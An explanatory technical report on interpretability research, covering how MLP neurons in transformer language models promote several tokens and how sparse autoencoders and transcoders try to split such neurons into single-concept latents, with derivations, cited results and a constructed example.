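# Splitting MLP neurons that promote several tokens with transcoders and sparse autoencoders

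## What does it mean for an MLP neuron to promote several tokens?

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Each MLP layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts, and neurons are attractive candidates for the basic parts because finding them requires no extra training. However, many neurons seem to have several functions. For example, a single neuron can raise the probability of many tokens, sometimes ones with no apparent connection, and this is visible directly in the weights. Researchers train auxiliary networks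 called sparse autoencoders and transcoders to stand in for neurons. These networks have a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers hope that each unit will have a single function.

### From activation to output

At every token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token, to get a logit for each token. A softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron as reading from the residual stream and writing to it. The neuron's input weights determine which directions in the stream it responds to, and when it responds,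 it adds a multiple of one vector, its output vector, to the stream.

In an older model such as GPT-2, a neuron has a single input vector $k_i$. If $x$ is the layer's input (usually a normalised copy of the residual stream) and $f$ a fixed nonlinear function, the neuron's activation is

$$a_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

Llama, Gemma and most other recent open models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors, a gate vector and an "up" vector:

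$$g_i = w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i.$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. So the gate product mostly settles whether the neuron fires at all, and the up product settles the sign. With either design, and leaving out bias terms, the layer's output is a weighted sum of output vectors $w_i$:

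$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i.$$

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses the same sum to define neurons in protein language models. Training fixes the vector $w_i$, and only the number $a_i$ changes from token to token. Gemma 3 4B, a mid-sized open model from Google, has 10,240 such vectors in each of its 34 layers.

### Reading an output vector in tokens

The standard way to interpret an output vector is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix $U$. This vocabulary projection, $z_i = w_i U$, gives one score per token. This way of reading neurons comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which justified it with a short derivation. If the model went straight from the neuron's addition to the unembedding, adding $a_i w_i$ to the stream would change the logit of token $t$ by $a_i z_{i,t}$,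 which multiplies its unnormalised probability by $\exp(a_i z_{i,t})$. With an activation of 2 and a score of 0.5, the factor is about 2.7.

The factor depends on each token's static score, which is the same for every input, and the neuron's dynamic activation, which varies with the input but is the same for every token. When the neuron fires, its activation multiplies every score in its list by the same number, so the neuron by itself can't raise the first token on the list without changing the second.

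A neuron raises a token's probability only if the token's factor exceeds the average factor, weighted by the probabilities the tokens already had. This is because the softmax divides by a total that the neuron also changes. A neuron that gave every token the same positive score would leave every probability unchanged. Geva and colleagues therefore simplify slightly when they treat a positive product as raising a token's probability and a negative one as lowering it.

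Practically every neuron gives every token some score, so a neuron "promotes several tokens" when it scores several of them well above the rest. Whoever reads the list of tokens chooses the cut-off. Geva and colleagues had annotators look at the top 30 tokens, while *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used the top 50 to describe the directions it extracted from neurons.

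The derivation assumes that nothing happens between the neuron and the unembedding, which is true at best for the last layer. The projection leaves out the effects of later attention and MLP layers, which may amplify the neuron's addition to the stream, cancel it or turn it into something else. It is most informative in late layers, where fewer layers remain to change the stream and the stream's directions line up best with those of the unembedding matrix. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore chose layers 18 and 22 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also included layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, reasoning that the projection still makes sense in early layers because this model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The shared matrix makes the scores meaningful as similarities to token embeddings, but not as predictions of the output.

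An early neuron may well start a computation that only later layers complete. Gerstner and Schütze found that in all 12 models they examined, neurons in early-middle layers tend to write back roughly the direction they respond to. They argue that this enriches the model's representation of a concept as a first step towards recalling facts about it. Some neurons, whatever their layer, have functions that a list of tokens will not reveal. Avrahamy and colleagues name two known kinds: mechanisms that regulate the model's confidence and features that track position in the text.

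### One concept or several

"Multi-token" covers two situations that call for different treatment. In one, the tokens all express the same concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found an example in neuron 7312 in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B-it while tracing how the model expresses distress. The tokens it promotes most are "apologize", "apology", "apologies", "apologizing" and "apologized". It also fires on such words, with its strongest recorded activation, 23.00, on "apologies" in a sentence excusing a month's delay. A dictionary with a separate unit for each form would have more units, but they would probably tell us little about this neuron, because the choice between "apology" and "apologizing" depends on grammar, which other parts of the model can supply.

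Neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, by contrast, is polysemantic, meaning that it is active for, or promotes, several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues decomposed its output vector with ROTATE, a method for splitting neuron weights. The components they list include one for riding ("ride", "bike", "motorcycle"), one for parents ("mother", "mom", "father") and one for machinery ("mechanical", "mechanism"). When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the parenting words and suppresses the other two groups. Splitting has an obvious use only for polysemantic neurons.

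A neuron can meet one side of that definition without meeting the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main example of a polysemantic neuron is number 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They call it polysemantic because of the words it fires on, which include "red", "transparent" and "display". Those words are evidence about the neuron's input and don't show which tokens it promotes.

Whether a neuron promotes one concept or several sometimes depends on the reader's judgment. Neuron 496 in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has output components for "follow", for "order" and "orders", and for "submission", "submit" and "obedience". These could be one concept, doing as one is told, or three related ones.

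Geva and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how common each kind of neuron is. They sampled 120 output vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and asked graduate students to find concepts, defined as patterns shared by at least four tokens, among each vector's top 30 tokens. The students found an average of 1.1 concepts per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, against about 0.5 in random vectors. On its face, this suggests that most neurons promote one concept.

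There is some reason not to rely on that average. In GPT-2, only 37% of the top tokens belonged to any recognised concept (compared with 16% for random vectors), so most of the tokens went unexplained. A second function that appeared in only three of the thirty top tokens would not have been counted. Geva and colleagues thought that the task was hard for people and that the counts were too low. Four years later, Avrahamy and colleagues assume that most such components are polysemantic.

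### Why a gated neuron has two lists

A ReLU function sets negative inputs to zero, so a plain neuron that uses one never has a negative activation and can only suppress its lowest-scoring tokens. In a gated neuron, $u_i$ can be positive or negative while the gate is open, so $a_i$ can be negative. When it is, the model subtracts the output vector, and every score changes sign. The neuron then promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list, which it suppresses when $a_i$ is positive.

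Shabalin and Piotrowski report that large activations of both signs are about equally common, and that the gate product is nearly always positive when they occur. (A weakly negative gate product makes $\sigma$ slightly negative, which reverses the activation's sign, but these activations are small.) They therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, which this report calls sign-split neurons.

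Each of the two units has its own preferred input. For large $g_i$ the function $\sigma$ is nearly the identity, so the activation is roughly the product $g_i u_i$, and its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x a_i \approx u_i\, w_i^{\text{gate}} + g_i\, w_i^{\text{up}}.$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are of similar size, this points along $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when $u_i$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these the neuron's two effective encoders and find them close to orthogonal. They attribute this to the gate and up vectors being nearly orthogonal, but the sum and difference of two vectors are orthogonal exactly when the vectors have equal length.

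Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it promotes different tokens depending on the sign of its activation. Avrahamy and colleagues found that its activation is positive on code with comparison operators and on formal text about polarity, where it promotes "negative" and "positive" along with dashes and closing brackets. On a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is −4.53, and the flipped vector promotes "wasn't" and "didn't", "until" with its counterparts in other languages, and "wait". The top of the neuron's projection shows only the tokens it promotes at positive activation. The top of neuron 6528's projection likewise leaves out the riding and machinery tokens that neuron promotes together at negative activation.

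Which half of a neuron is "positive" is an arbitrary result of training, because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, reversing the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. Not every neuron has an interpretable second half. For example, the tokens that the apology neuron suppresses are "Pension" and a few character fragments.

### Superposition

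The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. As Gerstner and Schütze summarise the argument, the meaningful concepts in a model correspond to directions that are not at right angles to each other, so the model can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. Activating one concept then slightly activates others, but this interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at the same time.

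A concept then corresponds to a small combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in several combinations. "Ride" and "mother" would share an output vector because two combinations happen to include the same neuron. The other neurons in the active combination could suppress the unwanted words, so that the layer promotes one concept even though a neuron in it promotes two. Some overlap between output vectors is unavoidable in Gemma 3 4B, because each layer has 10,240 of them and the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so at most a quarter of them could be mutually orthogonal.

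Even with superposition, some neurons can represent a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues argued in 2023 that concepts correspond to sparse combinations of neurons, and that a combination may consist of only one neuron. The apology neuron looks like an example of such a one-neuron combination.

### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

Judging neurons by eye is slow (an annotation took Geva and colleagues' students 8.5 minutes on average), so a number that separated one-concept neurons from mixtures would be useful. Avrahamy and colleagues propose the kurtosis of the vocabulary projection. Treating the scores $z$ over all tokens as a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, they define it as

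$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3.$$

The subtraction gives a Gaussian distribution a kurtosis of zero. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme scores dominate the result. If the 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary have Gaussian scores, moving just twenty of them to 20 standard deviations above the mean raises the kurtosis from 0 to about 11.6. Moving them the same distance below the mean would have the same effect, so we need a second statistic, the skewness, to tell whether the extreme tokens are promoted or suppressed.

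Mixtures should have low kurtosis, because an equal blend of $n$ independent score lists, each with kurtosis $K$, has kurtosis $K/n$. A list that blends enough concepts therefore looks Gaussian.

To test this idea, Avrahamy and colleagues compared "concept vectors" with random neurons from the same layers. Concept vectors, which Hong and colleagues identified in 2025, are output vectors that each promote one specific concept, and removing one damages the model's knowledge of that concept. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a separate test on OLMo-2-7B, median kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle and final layers, so the model learns this structure during training.

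This is decent evidence that kurtosis correlates with a neuron having one concept, but fairly weak evidence that it can be used to detect such neurons. A tenth of the random Llama neurons had higher kurtosis than the median concept vector, and it is unclear how many of those were one-concept neurons. The check is also a little circular, because the concept vectors were identified partly by their clean vocabulary projections.

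Kurtosis measures how concentrated the scores are and contains no information about meaning. The twenty extreme tokens in the example could be forms of one verb or twenty unrelated words, and the kurtosis would still be 11.6. A blend of two very sharp lists can easily have higher kurtosis than a single concept spread over many tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem in "glitch tokens", badly trained vocabulary entries whose embeddings have abnormal lengths. Directions aligned with these embeddings had very high kurtosis and no useful meaning, and the search for concepts kept ending at them until the researchers excluded the known glitch tokens.

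## How do sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace neurons with latents?

If superposition is the right account of polysemantic neurons, getting one unit per concept requires finding the combinations of neurons that represent concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders search for these combinations by training a second, wider network on vectors recorded from the model, whose weights stay fixed. The second network's hidden units are called latents (many papers say "features"). Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines its activation, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to that activation. An ordinary neuron has the same two parts, but latents differ in how many there are, how many are active at once, and what they are trained to match.

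### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 ReLU neurons. They recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens of text and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on them. For a recorded vector $v$, an SAE computes

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j \cdot (v - b) + c_j\big), \qquad \hat v = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

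where $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $j$, $f_j$ is its activation, and $b$ and $c_j$ are biases. Training minimises

$$\lVert v - \hat v \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j .$$

The first term compares the SAE's output with its input. The SAE could minimize this term alone by using 512 latents to copy the 512 neurons. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, so a latent lowers the total loss only if its decoder vector is a pattern that recurs in the data.

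With more latents than dimensions, the same $v$ can be written in infinitely many ways, and only the preference for few active latents singles one out. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over stronger algorithms for this problem, partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features from the activations that the model itself can't access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have roughly the same power to extract features.

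They had also tried a more direct approach, training a language model whose neurons rarely fire. Their explanation of why it failed is relevant to multi-token neurons. In a simple example, there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model gets that token right and guesses among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in the first two contexts and promotes both of their tokens, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. So next-token training can favour a neuron that promotes two unrelated tokens even without superposition. The SAE's squared error doesn't necessarily create the same incentive.

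Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, had more success with the direct approach. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted 87% of the time whether the neuron would fire on new text, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. Children's stories probably contain far fewer concepts than general text, so it's still unclear whether the approach would work for a larger model.

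### Where the SAE is attached

An SAE can reconstruct any vector in the model, and the choice of vector determines how its latents relate to neurons.

Bricken and colleagues used the neuron activations. There, $v$ has one entry per neuron, and a latent is a direction over neurons. The MLP's output is linear in the activations, so latent $j$ contributes

$$f_j \sum_i d_{ji}\, w_i$$

to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$. In effect the latent has an output vector of its own, a weighted sum of the neurons' output vectors. A latent for parents could include neuron 6528 from Gemma-2-2B-it along with other neurons that cancel its effect on "ride" and "mechanical".

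When a sparse autoencoder is applied to the MLP output, $v$ is the sum of the neurons' contributions and doesn't show which neurons produced it. The decoder vectors are in the same space as the neurons' output vectors, so the two can be compared directly. Finding which neurons activated latent $j$ requires calculating their contributions to its encoder product, which changes by $e_j \cdot w_i$ for each unit of activation in neuron $i$.

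On the residual stream, $v$ also includes the embedding and everything that earlier layers added, so a latent there may be unrelated to the neurons of the nearest MLP layer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites a finding that SAEs at neighbouring points of the stream learn very similar latents, whereas SAEs on neighbouring MLP layers learn different ones.

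### Transcoders

A transcoder bypasses the neurons. It receives the MLP layer's input $x$ and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + c_j), \qquad \hat y = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j .$$

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, apart from a bias. Others had proposed transcoders earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) were the first to test them properly, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

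Transcoders are meant for tracing circuits, the chains of units behind a particular behaviour. To find out how an SAE latent before an MLP layer affects one after it, we have to go through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer holds only for the text we tried. With transcoders in both layers, latent $i$ in the earlier layer directly contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to the input of latent $j$ in the later one. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

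The same method works for tokens, as the input-side counterpart of the vocabulary projection. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a latent in GPT-2 small's first layer by the token embeddings to find the tokens that would activate it most. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

The drawback is that the latents are not the model's own neurons. Each latent of an SAE trained on neuron activations can still be written as a list of neurons, but a transcoder is trained to find any set of latents that produces the right output, whether or not the model computes it that way.

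### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token. Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly because a count doesn't change smoothly. There are three common workarounds.

The L1 penalty replaces the count of active latents with the sum of their activations, so it penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence. For a single latent with a decoder vector of length one and an ideal activation of $m$, minimising $(m - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = m - \lambda/2$, which is always too small. Training could also reduce the penalty by making the decoder vectors longer and the activations smaller, so Bricken and colleagues held the decoder vectors at length one.

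TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance without a sparsity penalty. Its weakness is that a comma gets as many latents as the most informative word in the sentence.

JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_j$. An encoder product above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The number of active latents can then vary between tokens. This method still needs a penalty, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, and Shabalin and Piotrowski both use

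$$\lambda \sum_j \tanh\big(c\, f_j\, \lVert d_j \rVert\big).$$

The tanh function levels off at one. With $c = 4$, the value Shabalin and Piotrowski use, and a decoder vector of length one, the penalty is $0.96\lambda$ for an activation of 0.5 and $\lambda$ for an activation of 5. The penalty is therefore close to a true count of active latents, and it hardly shrinks large activations. The factor $\lVert d_j \rVert$ prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate.

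### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

With $k$ latents active, a small change to the input can move a transcoder's output in at most $k$ directions. A real MLP layer has far more neurons active and can respond in many more. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a linear path that goes straight from input to output:

$$\hat y = W_2\, \text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2 .$$

They call this a skip transcoder. It lowers the reconstruction error, but the contribution of $W_{\text{skip}}$ is not part of any latent, and they left interpreting it to future work. If the skip path carried a neuron's promotion of some token, a complete list of the active latents would not include it.

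Ameisen and colleagues changed the output side instead. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'},$$

where $f^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents at layer $\ell'$, and all layers train together. This makes circuits shorter, since one latent can stand in for a chain of similar latents in successive layers. It also makes the comparison with neurons harder. A neuron writes to the stream once, in its own layer, so a latent with a dozen decoder vectors has no exact counterpart among the neurons, and there is some doubt about whether such latents follow the model's own computation. Ordinary per-layer transcoders remain in use for circuits,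 for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

### Measuring the fit

Two further measures accompany L0. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar y \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. An FVU of zero is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one is no better than always predicting the average. It can be higher than one.

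The KL divergence measures what happens to the model's predictions when the reconstruction takes the place of the original. If $p$ is the model's original next-token distribution and $q$ the new one, it is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

averaged over positions. Some papers instead report the increase in cross-entropy loss, meaning how much worse the altered model predicts real text.

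FVU counts errors in all directions equally, while errors in directions that later layers ignore barely affect KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore distinguish reconstruction, which FVU measures, from replacement, which KL measures.

### Are transcoder latents easier to interpret?

In the main comparison, Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders on MLP layers of four models, and plain transcoders on the smallest, Pythia-160M. All of them used TopK and were trained to predict the MLP output, the SAEs from that output itself and the transcoders from the MLP input.

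To score a latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages on which it fired, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, and asked for an explanation. The same model then used the explanation to judge fifty new passages where the latent fired and fifty where it didn't. In the detection test, the model judged whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the highlighted tokens are the ones the latent fires on. Guessing would score 50% on both. Each score below is an average over about 500 latents. The scores are listed in the order SAE / transcoder / skip transcoder, with a dash where there was no plain transcoder.

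| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Increase in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
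| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

The skip transcoders did best on every measure. The plain transcoders were nearly as interpretable and more interpretable than the SAEs, but they damaged the model's predictions more than the SAEs did. The gap in interpretability was smallest for Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

One possible explanation is that the MLP's input is easier to describe than its output, whatever the training target. Dunefsky and colleagues compared fifty transcoder latents with fifty latents from an SAE trained on MLP *inputs*, all from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and rated them without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. A difference this small could easily be chance, but we would expect a small difference if most of the advantage came from the input.

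Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, also found little difference with a similar automated test. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, ready-made transcoders scored 0.790 and SAEs on the MLP output scored 0.782. But when one of the researchers judged fifty latents of each kind by hand, he or she found 27 interpretable transcoder latents and 15 interpretable SAE latents. Most of the difference came from latents that respond to surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

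A latent can be interpretable without being one that the model uses, and ordinary models have no known set of correct latents to compare against. Korznikov and colleagues could make this comparison in their story model, because its sparse neurons are known and mostly interpretable. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of one layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active, the same as the layer itself. For each neuron's output vector, they found the closest decoder vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while random directions would give about 0.24 with this many vectors in 256 dimensions. The SAE was therefore fairly far from finding the neurons, although it could have used their output vectors as its decoder vectors.

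This is good evidence that training latents to predict the output from the input makes them more like the neurons. That is the right result in the story model, but in an ordinary model, where a neuron may promote several unrelated tokens, the same tendency could make the neuron harder to split. The transcoder's error was also about a quarter of the SAE's, though that may be particular to this model. *DifFRACT* (2026) made the same comparison on an image generator and found transcoders only equal or modestly better at the same L0.

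### The MLP layer as a narrow transcoder

As Ye and colleagues point out, an MLP layer already does what these dictionaries do, except that it is narrower and much less sparse. To make it sparse, one can keep the $k$ neurons with the largest activations and drop the others:

$$\hat y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} a_i\, w_i .$$

Keeping only the top ten neurons per token requires no training, and it removes more than three quarters of the transcoder's advantage over unmodified neurons. On the automated test that gave the transcoder 0.790, unmodified neurons scored 0.710 and the top ten scored 0.772. The whole range is narrow, since a randomly initialised transformer scored 0.679. However, ten neurons reproduce much less of the layer's output. The result also conflicts with an earlier one that Paulo and colleagues cite, in which SAE latents scored far better than neurons even after top-$k$ selection.

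Ye and colleagues' formula selects the largest values, so in a gated layer it discards the strongly negative activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead select sign-split neurons by absolute value. Neuron $i$ then supplies two latents, where $w_i$ is its column of the layer's last weight matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$:

| | Activation | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive half | $\max(a_i, 0)$ | $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$ | $w_i$ |
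| Negative half | $\max(-a_i, 0)$ | $-(w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}})$ | $-w_i$ |

(Shabalin and Piotrowski write the second encoder without the minus sign, which is there so that a strong match gives a positive product.) The decoders are exact but the encoders are approximate. With the gate open, the activation is roughly

$$g_i u_i = \tfrac14\big[(u_i + g_i)^2 - (u_i - g_i)^2\big],$$

so the positive half grows with the square of its match to the first encoder, and a match to the other encoder counts against it. A transcoder latent grows linearly and has no such second term. The baseline itself runs on the true activations $a_i$, and the encoder vectors only serve to compare neurons with latents.

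In Gemma 3 4B, this gives a dictionary of 20,480 units per layer, compared with about 262,000 in the widely used Gemma Scope transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the top $k$ units per token, where $k$ is 32, 64 or 128. They select these units separately within each layer because a single activation threshold would not work for the whole model. In Qwen 3, the activation needed to reach the top $k$ grows about tenfold from early to late layers.

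This is the fair baseline for judging a transcoder, since both sides get the same number of active units and neither has to represent two opposite effects with one unit. A transcoder still has an advantage because training lets its active latents make up for whatever the inactive ones leave out. To even this out, Shabalin and Piotrowski also test versions of the baseline in which a trained linear map $W_{\text{recon}}$ corrects the summed output, with or without a skip path like the one in skip transcoders. However, this correction changes every output vector $w_i$ to $W_{\text{recon}}\, w_i$, which may not promote the same tokens that the neuron promotes in the model.

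## Can a neuron's output be split when its output direction is fixed?

A neuron's activation scales all its token scores equally, so the logit changes it produces for any two tokens $A$ and $B$ have the same ratio, $z_{i,A}/z_{i,B}$, on every input.

For example, neuron 6528 in Gemma-2-2B-it promotes riding and machinery words together when its activation is negative, whether the text is about bicycles or engines. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that Gemma 3 models also normalise each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This multiplies every neuron's contribution by a common factor and a fixed set of weights, so the ratio between a neuron's effects on different words still doesn't depend on the input.

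Training a dictionary can't change this ratio, but several latents can replace the neuron. They can divide up the contexts in which it fires (an input-side split) or the tokens it promotes (an output-side split).

### Dividing the contexts

Suppose a neuron fires in several distinct kinds of context. We can give each kind its own latent, with activation $f_j = a_i$ in contexts of kind $j$ and zero elsewhere, and use the neuron's output vector as every decoder vector. Then

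$$\sum_j f_j\, w_i = a_i\, w_i .$$

The reconstruction is exact, and only one latent is active at a time. Neuron 5039 in Gemma 3 4B, which fires on "red", "transparent" and "display", could be split into three latents that are each easy to describe. But each latent would still promote all the tokens that the neuron promotes.

Splitting a neuron by its input contexts may be more useful than splitting it by its output tokens. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 inputs that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in WikiLM, and found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Annotators later looked at the top tokens of output vectors from the same model and found an average of 1.5 concepts per vector. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since a pattern needed three examples and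 a concept four, and sentences are probably easier to interpret than bare tokens. Still, the gap suggests that a typical neuron's inputs are more varied than its outputs.

The detection and fuzzing tests only measure how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires. A dictionary could therefore score much higher than neurons through input-side splits alone, without separating any of the tokens that a neuron promotes.

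Some transcoder latents seem to respond to a narrower set of inputs than the neurons they resemble. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents closely matching a neuron typically fire about a third as often as the neuron does. Such a latent may represent just one of the neuron's meanings, but it would also fire less often if it were simply inactive whenever the neuron's activation was weak.

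### Dividing the tokens

On paper, it is easy to divide a neuron's tokens. Any output vector can be written as a sum of parts, $w_i = v_1 + \dots + v_J$, with each part promoting a different group of tokens. The neuron's contribution is then

$$a_i\, w_i = a_i v_1 + \dots + a_i v_J ,$$

and every part has the same activation. If we made each part a latent, they would all switch on and off together. Avrahamy and colleagues make this point about the components that ROTATE extracts, which they call vocabulary channels. Different inputs activate different channels of a neuron's input vector, but the channels of its output vector all contribute whenever the neuron fires. They therefore tested only the input channels for how well they account for individual activations. Deleting an output channel from the weights does remove its tokens, but the result is a different neuron.

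A sparse dictionary also has a reason not to divide a neuron in this way. With decoder vectors of length one, the latent for part $j$ needs an activation of $a_i \lVert v_j \rVert$, so for a positive $a_i$ the L1 penalty is proportional to

$$a_i \sum_j \lVert v_j \rVert \;\ge\; a_i\, \lVert w_i \rVert ,$$

with equality only if all the parts point the same way. Two orthogonal parts of equal length cost 41% more than the undivided neuron. Under TopK, they take up two of the $k$ places instead of one.

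The only useful output-side split that a single neuron allows is the split by sign, because the two halves never fire together. Any further separation has to come from other neurons. If we write the layer's output as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = a_i\, w_i + r(x), \qquad r(x) = \sum_{k \ne i} a_k\, w_k ,$$

then a single latent can reproduce it only if its decoder vector points along $a_i w_i + r(x)$. When no other neuron fires, $r(x)$ is zero and the decoder vector has to point along $w_i$ (or $-w_i$). When others do fire, it can point elsewhere, but only because of what those neurons add.

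### A constructed example

In the following invented example, three neurons affect three tokens. Each neuron is either off or has an activation of 1, and the numbers are changes to the logits.

| Neurons firing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| 1 and 3 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

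No single neuron affects A alone, but all three together do. One latent with the decoder vector (4, 0, 0) can therefore replace the three neurons exactly, and it is also sparser. A sparse autoencoder on the neuron activations could detect the combination with

$$f = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 - 2),$$

which is 1 when all three neurons fire and 0 otherwise.

If neuron 1 fires alone, the layer promotes A and B equally, so no faithful latent can leave B out. The closest output that affects only A is (2, 0, 0), which misses half of the squared length of the true output. If these were the only three tokens and they started out equally likely, the layer would give A and B a probability of 47% each. Using the A-only output instead would make the dictionary look cleaner than the layer, but only by changing the prediction to 79% for A and 11% for B.

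To be accurate in both situations, a dictionary needs the A latent and a second latent that copies neuron 1, promoting A and B. Neuron 1 contributes to the layer's output in both situations, with the same output vector. The dictionary therefore splits the layer's joint output, and whether it separates a neuron's tokens depends on which other neurons fire with that neuron.

The proportions in which the neurons fire also matter. If neuron 3 fires at half strength while the others fire fully, the output is (4, 1, 1), which promotes B and C again. A latent has one fixed decoder vector, so it can represent a group of neurons only to the extent that they fire in roughly constant proportions.

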